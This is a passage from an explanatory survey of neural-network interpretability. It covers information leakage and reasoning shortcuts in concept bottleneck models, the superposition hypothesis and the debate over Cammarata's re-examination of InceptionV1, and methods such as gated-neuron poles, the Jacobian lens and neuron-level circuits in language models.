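Here I(a, y) is the mutual information between a and the label y, which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. In the example of the two species, the true concept gives no information about the label and the score fully determines it, so CTL is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information the estimated concepts give about each other with how much the true concepts do.

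Leakage can be present even when accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of coloured three-dimensional shapes that both had perfect label and concept accuracy. When they replaced all the concepts with their true values, one model did as well as a final layer trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The two models could be distinguished beforehand by their leakage scores. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost through correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is useful as a warning but predicts the size of the loss only loosely.

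*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage more simply, as any accuracy above the highest achievable from the true concepts alone. For the two species, leakage is 50 percentage points. This measure is easy to interpret, but it can't detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the label, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The information-based measures have to be estimated, which is a practical weakness. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate it.

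A model can have a low CTL score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and nearly zero for an energy-based variant, with one training run per design. The variant scored so low because it predicts the label from the image, bypassing the concepts.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: an incomplete list of concepts, too little weight (λ) on concept errors, concept scores that can carry more information than the annotations, and a final layer of the wrong form for the task. Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. When λ exceeded about 10, the models in their experiments learned the task poorly or began to leak more again.

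### Making the scores binary

A hard concept bottleneck model passes only yes or no to the final layer, so it can't use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard models with three soft ones, which pass on graded scores or richer representations:

| Data set | Network without concepts | Soft models | Hard models |
|---|---|---|---|
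| CUB (birds) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

Using binary scores barely lowers accuracy on the birds. On PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, the hard models nearly fail at classification even though they get 98% of the concepts right. The hard and soft models were trained separately, so the gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy one model would lose if its scores were rounded. A better comparison is with a predictor given the true binary concepts, which reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models score about 60 points higher, and that difference must come from information that the concept names don't cover.

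Binary scores keep extra information out of the final layer, but they don't ensure that the extractor detects the intended concepts. Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on synthetic pictures in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another. All six models, hard and soft, recognised the new attribute less often than chance (28% to 34%), probably because they had memorised each species' usual attributes. A network that has recognised a crow can predict black wings without detecting them, and training would never penalise this because the standard bird annotations are the same for every crow.

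### When the model also learns the rule

The reasoning shortcuts in the previous section arose under a fixed, correct rule. A concept bottleneck model usually learns its rule, the label predictor, from data. If it is also trained without concept labels, its concepts and rule can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training labels perfectly, but its concepts and rule don't match the true ones, even after harmless renaming.

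In the earlier task, a model decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. If the training data includes every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one, a model that reads each digit only as 0 for even or 1 for odd, as before, can now also learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, since odd minus even gives 1 and the other two kinds of pair give 0. The rule fails when an even digit is followed by an odd one, because the result is −1. Many more such solutions are possible when the model learns the rule as well as the concepts. For a version of the parity task with a small range of digits, the researchers counted 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 when the concepts and the rule are learned jointly.

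They then trained models on three tasks, one of which, adding two digits, has no joint shortcuts. The table gives the F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. To test the rule by itself, the researchers fed it the true concepts, reordered to match the learned ones as well as possible.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
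|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The difference between the first row and the other two is good evidence for the theory. When the task determined the concepts, the model learned them without any concept labels. In the other two tasks, it answered well but used concepts that were mostly wrong.

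Another experiment withheld the pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, as in the subtraction example, and varied the supervision:

| Concept labels | Training of the rule on true concepts | Familiar kinds of pair | Withheld kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A label score of 0.01 is far below chance, as we would expect if the model had learned something like the subtraction rule. Neither kind of supervision was enough on its own.

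Most of the less demanding mitigations failed. The researchers had the model reconstruct its input, spread its outputs over all concept values, or give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning). On the parity task, none of these, even combined, improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging different digits, but that doesn't ensure the model identifies each digit correctly. Reading each digit separately wasn't sufficient either, since the extractor already did this in all the experiments.

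### Concepts labelled by other models

Concept labels would help with all of this, but getting them from experts is expensive. Many recent designs therefore get them from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. For example, the label-free concept bottleneck model trains its concept layer to reproduce scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked such labels against the standard annotations and found that quality varied widely. On the birds, the object detector Grounding DINO achieved 97% precision and 90% recall. On celebrity portraits, the best annotator was a small version of LLaVA, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On computer-generated coloured shapes, CLIP was the most precise, with only 32% precision and 30%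 recall. The shapes look easy to a person, and the researchers suspect that the synthetic images were too unlike the annotators' training data. Vision-language models have improved a lot since then, so these error rates are probably out of date.

The models trained on such labels still often gave good answers. On the shapes, the label-free model reached a label F1 of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on the standard annotations. But its disentanglement score was 0.28, compared with 0.99 for the model trained on the standard annotations. A score of 1 means that each learned concept tracks a single true one.

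To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. They then predicted the label from the learned scores and from the true values, starting with only the least relevant concepts and adding the others one by one. The learned scores leak if they predict the label better than the true values do. The leakage score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.64 for the label-free model on the shapes and 0.18 for the model with standard annotations. On the portraits, it was 0.92 for a model with Grounding DINO's labels and 0.41 for the model with standard annotations. On the birds, it was at most 0.02 for the machine-labelled models and 0.10 for the model with standard annotations. Models with human labels can therefore leak too, sometimes more than models with machine labels.

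Later work has found the same weakness in the label-free design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concept annotations, so a model that relies on their meaning should perform at chance. The label-free model still leaked strongly, because its final layer predicts the class from the graded scores. Better annotators wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a score can measure its concept accurately and still carry other information.

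### Incomplete lists and open side channels

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. A jointly trained model may encode information about the spread in the score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the correction removes that information and changes the recommendation for no medical reason.

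*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such cases are a reason to organise leakage better. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the model retains the missing information and correcting a concept changes only the part of the representation that belongs to that concept.

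Two designs attempt this openly. A side channel adds unlabelled units next to the named ones, so that the extra information has somewhere else to go. A concept embedding model replaces each score with a pair of vectors computed from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". If p is the estimated probability of the concept, the final layer receives

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors can carry other information about the image, so the correction doesn't remove that information. In the two-species example, v⁺ could still differ between species A and B after the ornithologist confirms the dark wing.

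Extra capacity alone isn't enough, and some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for label errors made after all the listed concepts have been set to their true values, so the label predictor has to learn to use the corrected values. In a bird task cut down to 22 concepts, a model with 500 unlabelled units and this penalty reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. The model with the penalty predicted concepts about as accurately as the other and gained more from corrections.

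That is strong evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but weaker evidence that the model remains interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two runs of the independent model. The leading named concepts therefore keep their roles. But the model's advantage of about 26 percentage points depends on unnamed units, and the comparison doesn't show what those units track. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same list of concepts can't give a complete explanation either, and is much less accurate.

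Parisini and colleagues warn that when a concept embedding model responds well to corrections, this isn't evidence of low leakage, because a leakier model may respond better. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that embeddings tend to amplify leakage, and in the *Measuring What Matters* comparison, concept embedding models had about twice the CTL of the ordinary model. Koh and colleagues had already raised the related concern that the extra units in a side channel may also track a listed concept, in which case changing the concept's named score doesn't change all the information the model uses about it.

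Whether the trade is acceptable depends on what the user needs. With a well-trained side channel, the doctor could correct the tumour grade without erasing the clues about the cancer's spread. But she couldn't tell from the list of concepts whether those clues had determined the recommendation.

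## Superposition as an explanation of neurons with several meanings

Most networks have no concept layer, so a researcher who wants to explain a network has to find its units first. Neurons are the obvious candidates. They worked well as units for the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1, but deeper in the same network the researchers found a neuron, 4e:55, that fired strongly for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and 4e:55 became the standard example. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gave the usual interpretation that cats and cars had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and that the neuron had simply ended up with two unrelated features.

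Such neurons can't be explained the way curves were, by treating each weight as a link between two concepts. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later unit could mean that cats help activate that unit, that cars do, or that both do. A path through ten neurons with two meanings each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings, and the weights alone don't determine which the network uses.

### Concepts as directions

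The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, takes two more specific claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah. A network represents several concepts at once by adding their directions, and it represents a more intense or more certain concept by a longer vector. If wᵢ is the direction of concept i and xᵢ is its strength, the activation vector is

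h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

This formula doesn't require directions to line up with neurons, and it allows more concepts than dimensions. In superposition, a model represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space with d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number grows exponentially with d. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.03, compared with 1 for identical directions.

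The hypothesis has a lot of support. Simple linear probes can read many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to the activations often steers a model's behaviour as intended. But Hewitt found exceptions in ordinary language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, and their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt concedes that some directions may still be truly linear. But the results show that researchers can't assume linearity in any particular case, and the theory of superposition mostly does assume it.

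### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n invented feature values, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a vector h with fewer than n entries, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

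Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error multiplied by a number called its importance. Before the offset and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

wᵢ·h = (wᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j

The sum at the end is interference, the part of the readout that comes from other features. It does damage only when those features are active, so it does little damage if features are sparse (rarely active). Importance determines which features are worth storing despite the interference.

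Elhage and colleagues tested a network that had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In other versions, the features formed triangles and tetrahedrons. The change from one way of storing a feature to another was abrupt, and the researchers compare it to a phase change.

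### Three features in two dimensions

A triangle is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the features are "cat face", "car front" and "lettering", and their directions are unit vectors at 30°, 150° and 270°. As coordinates these are (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). Any two of them are 120° apart and have a dot product of −0.5. With offsets of zero, the network gives:

| Active features | h | Readouts (cat, car, lettering) | After ReLU |
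|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat face and car front | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. Two active features are each read at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, exactly two are active together in about 3 cases in 10,000, and all three in one case in a million.

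The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the third. If the features are equally important, dropping one adds about 0.0099 to the average squared error, even when the network always outputs that feature's average value. The triangle adds about 0.00015, roughly 65 times less. The triangle no longer has the lower error once each feature is active more than a third of the time. At 1% activity, it is still better when the features differ in importance, unless the third is only about a hundredth as important as the other two.

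If we treat the two entries of h as neurons, the second has the value 0.5 for a cat face, 0.5 for a car front and −1 for lettering. A later layer can still tell cats from cars by reading along the cat direction, which gives 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car. But a researcher who collected the images that excite the second neuron most would find both cats and cars, and might wrongly conclude that the network can't tell them apart.

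If we turn all three directions back by 30°, so that they lie at 0°, 120° and 240°, every dot product and every error stays the same. But the first neuron now responds positively only to cat faces, and the second only to car fronts. The network still stores three features in two dimensions, but someone who looked only at positive responses would see two neurons with one meaning each and miss the lettering. Training in this model doesn't favor either set of angles, because the compressed layer, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis.

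### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, while superposition is a hypothesis about how many features share a space. The rotated triangle has superposition, but none of its neurons looks polysemantic. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular and don't interfere, yet the second neuron responds positively to both. In this case a researcher can rotate the axes until each one carries a single feature, which no rotation can do for three features in a plane.

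Some calculations also require neurons that mix their inputs. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a neuron that computes (x + y)² will fire whenever either number is large. Someone who varies one input at a time would see two seemingly unrelated triggers. Alternatively, the inputs that activate a neuron may share a property that the researcher overlooked, in which case the neuron has a single meaning.

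By the mid-2020s, many researchers thought superposition was the main reason neurons have several meanings. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write that recent evidence suggests this. One indirect argument, from the discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, is that searching activations for sparse directions works surprisingly well, though it is easy to imagine principal component analysis, which looks for a few perpendicular directions of greatest variation, working better. An objection in the same discussion is that the evidence shows only that neurons don't each do a single thing (polysemanticity), which both sides accepted.

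The toy model also stores features without computing anything from them. Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them, because a nonlinear step acts on the interference as well as the signal. Elhage and colleagues showed that small models can do some computation of this kind, and suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a later toy model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and traced its advantage to an accident of the set-up. A noisy residual stream mixed the inputs, which amounted to mixing the target outputs too, and the model did better by learning the mixture. The gain grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. The evidence that networks can store features in superposition is therefore considerably stronger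 than the evidence that they do much of their computation that way.

### Cammarata's re-examination of InceptionV1

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its evidence for superposition in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the early image models were messy because of poor architecture and weak tools, and that he and Olah misread the two famous examples.

He proposes that the cats and cars that activate neuron 4e:55 do have something in common. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), the neuron responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards, which occurs in cat faces and car fronts but also in fox faces, flames and jets of water. Rounded shapes suppress it. Researchers had relied heavily on synthetic images generated to excite a neuron as much as possible, and these contain incidental details. The training set is full of cats and dogs, so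 the images showed whiskers and fur even though the neuron was responding to a geometric shape.

The foxes and the water jets are good evidence, because a neuron with two arbitrary triggers would not be expected to respond to them. Still, V shapes are common, and a determined reader can find a similarity between almost any two objects. A stricter test would use drawings of bare V shapes at various angles, much as Olah and colleagues used synthetic curves for the curve detectors.

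The other example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons in the next layer. In 2020 Cammarata and Olah thought the network had stored the car feature in an unlikely combination of neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another with the right structure. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes the new interpretation, which Cammarata's team reached by tracing the signals and cutting connections. In this interpretation, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and they pass that information to both the car and dog circuits.

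Whether later computation can separate overlapping features matters more than how they are labelled. In the toy model, a stored feature is useful only because Wᵀ can recover it. If nothing downstream separates the overlapping features, they aren't stored in that sense.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, using the same training data and almost the same number of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges 99–100% of those in the retrained version to be easily interpretable. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain the difference. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds.

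In the most direct test, Cammarata deliberately cut an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. DeepTech深科技 reports that neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, replaced the neurons that had detected curves at particular angles. If networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated features together, the layer should instead have been full of neurons that combined unrelated features. 高 adds that the layer has no residual stream through which signals could bypass it.

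That supports Cammarata's account, though perhaps less than it seems to. In the toy model, superposition helps only with features that are rarely active, and almost every photograph contains curves. So the toy model may also predict ten neurons that merge similar curves. Studying a layer that detects rare, unrelated objects would better distinguish the two theories.

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with recursive generalization. On this account, a neuron starts with one trigger during training and develops others from it, which lead to more in turn. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Both theories predict neurons with a strange assortment of triggers, but explain it differently. Under superposition, two concepts can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings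 would have worked almost as well, whereas under recursive generalization each new trigger is related to an earlier one.

高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and broccoli. A long enough chain can connect anything to anything, so a chain that somebody invents after seeing the triggers is weak evidence. Following the neuron through training gives much better evidence because it shows whether the links appeared in the right order, and Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons grow. Even then, a name such as "iy" would not fit "do it yourself". Recursive generalization explains the assortment of triggers, but the researcher still has to describe all of them.

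Other researchers have mostly reacted cautiously. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

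Older evidence on that question comes from the same network, InceptionV1, whose early layers seemed to lack curve detectors for some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors in combinations of neurons, and these filled the gaps. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. These results count against the view that reading individual neurons is enough, but they don't prove superposition. A curve at 45° could excite detectors for 30° and 60° together, and that combination would then track the missing orientation even if the layer had enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

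### Compression in the residual stream

ConvNeXt, the newer design in Cammarata's comparison, also differs from the original InceptionV1 in having residual connections. The overlap between features could therefore have moved out of the neurons and into the residual stream.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features in language models to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for expecting this.

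- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If neurons with overlapping meanings also read from a stream with overlapping features, interference enters at both stages.
- The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In a transformer with 32 layers, and four times as many neurons per layer as the stream has dimensions, 128 neurons write into the stream for every dimension it has. Their output directions have to overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.
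- A network could correct some of the errors, but doing so would probably cost more capacity than the extra features are worth.
- A method called VPD, from the interpretability company Goodfire, breaks a model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a few of which are needed for any given input. It finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs computed more features than they have neurons, one would expect more.

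The arithmetic behind the need for compression in the residual stream is hard to dispute, but the argument about error correction is less secure. In GPT-2, small changes to an activation in random directions have little effect on later computation, and the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* suggests that the model may be suppressing the noise that superposition creates. If so, at least one model devotes resources to error correction. The count from VPD is reliable only if the method finds every subcomponent, since missing rarely used ones would also produce a low count.

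If Linsefors is right, the toy model describes the residual stream fairly well but the MLP poorly. Direct examinations of language-model neurons also suggest this, including *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

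Some current work, such as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), still assumes superposition in both neurons and the residual stream. The paper holds that each neuron contributes to several features, and that the stream would make a network hard to interpret even if researchers had a perfect list of features. The direct effect of one feature on a later one depends on the dot product between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. In a crowded stream this product is rarely zero, so a large weight can connect two features that never occur together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features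 were never active at the same time. Even if each neuron had a single meaning, a researcher relying on the weights alone could therefore identify both features in a connection correctly and still describe an effect that never happens.

One reply to Cammarata concerns the number of neurons a model uses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its most active neurons a model must keep for each token so that its prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. This isn't evidence of superposition, since every one of those neurons could have a single clear meaning. But even if they all did, a complete neuron-by-neuron account of one token in the largest model would have hundreds of thousands of entries.

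## Describing neurons by their effect on the output

Most of the evidence for and against superposition concerns what makes a neuron fire. Researchers can also describe a neuron by what it does after firing, and this description is sometimes much simpler. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap, who present this example, point out that an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

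### Gated neurons and their two signs

In the earlier MLP formula, neuron i adds aᵢuᵢ to the residual stream, where aᵢ is its activation and uᵢ is its fixed output vector. The input changes only aᵢ, so it can change the size or sign of the neuron's contribution, but the contribution always lies along the same line. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and a neuron adds its own direction whenever the context activates it.

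The architecture alone guarantees that anything that activates a neuron, whether the password tool or the Gospel, leads to a multiple of the same output vector. This would be true even of a neuron with a hundred unrelated triggers. Evidence is needed to show that the rest of the model treats that vector as one recognisable concept.

Llama, Qwen and most other current language models use gated neurons, which compute their activation from two readouts. If g and v are the neuron's two input vectors, its activation is

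a = SiLU(g·h) × (v·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first readout therefore works as a gate, which is open when g·h is positive. The second readout can have either sign, and so can the activation:

| Gate readout g·h | Second readout v·h | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7u |
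| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7u |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3u |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.3u |

A gated neuron can thus have strong, opposite effects in different contexts. Researchers call the two signs of its activation its poles and describe each separately. The John neuron's gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds −u. Someone who looked up the words that +u promotes would get the neuron's effect backwards.

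### From an output vector to words

An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so researchers use a lens to translate it. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into something people can partly interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. The simplest lens compares the output vector directly with the vectors the model uses at the end to score each possible next token. This ignores what the layers in between would have done with the output vector.

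The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what those layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the procedure in terms of nudges:

1. Run the model on some text and change the residual stream at layer ℓ very slightly.
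2. Record how the final layer moves in response. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for how much each number in the final vector changes per unit of change in each number at layer ℓ.
3. Average the Jacobians over many positions and prompts to get one matrix, Jℓ.
4. Multiply Jℓ by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token.

For a neuron in layer ℓ with the output vector u, the score of token t is then

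score(t) = eₜ · (Jℓu)

where eₜ is the row of the unembedding that belongs to t. An invented example with two dimensions shows why the middle step matters. Suppose the neuron adds −u = (2, −1), the rows of Jℓ are (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), and the vectors for "John" and "Mary" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Compared directly, the output scores 1 for "John" and 3 for "Mary". But the later layers turn (2, −1) into (1, 1), which scores 2 for "John" and 0 for "Mary". The simple lens would have given the neuron the wrong name.

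Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts the J-lens finds as a small privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron that contributes to the automatic part may have a specific function that no list of words expresses. The averaging in step 3 is another weakness, because a nudge can have different effects in different contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions give very noisy results, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But it still has only one matrix per layer, so it gives a vector's typical effect and can be wrong about a particular sentence.

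For this reason, it is best to treat a lens readout as a hypothesis and test it on the model. Shone and Dunlap tested their readouts by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This addresses an old concern that each layer might use its own code, which researchers would have to learn separately.

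### Circuits made of neurons

Readable neurons would be of little use if even simple behaviour depended on tens of thousands of them. Researchers had generally believed that circuits built from neurons were much larger than those built from sparse autoencoder latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The strength of this preference is m, the score of "have" minus the score of "has".

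The researchers estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to m, kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit is complete, the model's preference should disappear. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and evaluated them on 40 held-out pairs.

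About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons per token were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller. Arora and colleagues trace the earlier belief that latents give smaller circuits to two choices of method. Previous comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Those entries are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status, and using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

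The comparison is convincing because both kinds of unit were tested on the same task in the same model, and additional results from two Gemma 2 models support it. But it concerns the number of units, and a circuit can be small without any of its neurons having a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues' second case gives more evidence about meaning. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, a model has to work out the state first. The researchers found small sets of neurons that carry out such steps, for instance from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons.

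### How many jobs a neuron has

The most widely reported figure comes from Cammarata's team, which audited the neurons of the language model Qwen3-32B. The team provisionally estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. Around 7% do two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, by contrast, researchers at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

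Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more detailed study in November 2026. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs (the experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. They first tested how much weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters for naming neurons because weak activations are often the hardest to interpret.

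For each strong activation, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped activations with similar connections into modes of the neuron. Texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron's connections are similar for each, and similar texts can belong to different modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

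Modes also make up for a limitation of the J-lens, which averages over contexts and so hides how a neuron's effect varies between them. A neuron adds the same vector in every context, but later neurons receive that vector together with everything else in the residual stream, so they can respond to it differently when, for example, the rest of the text is about storms.

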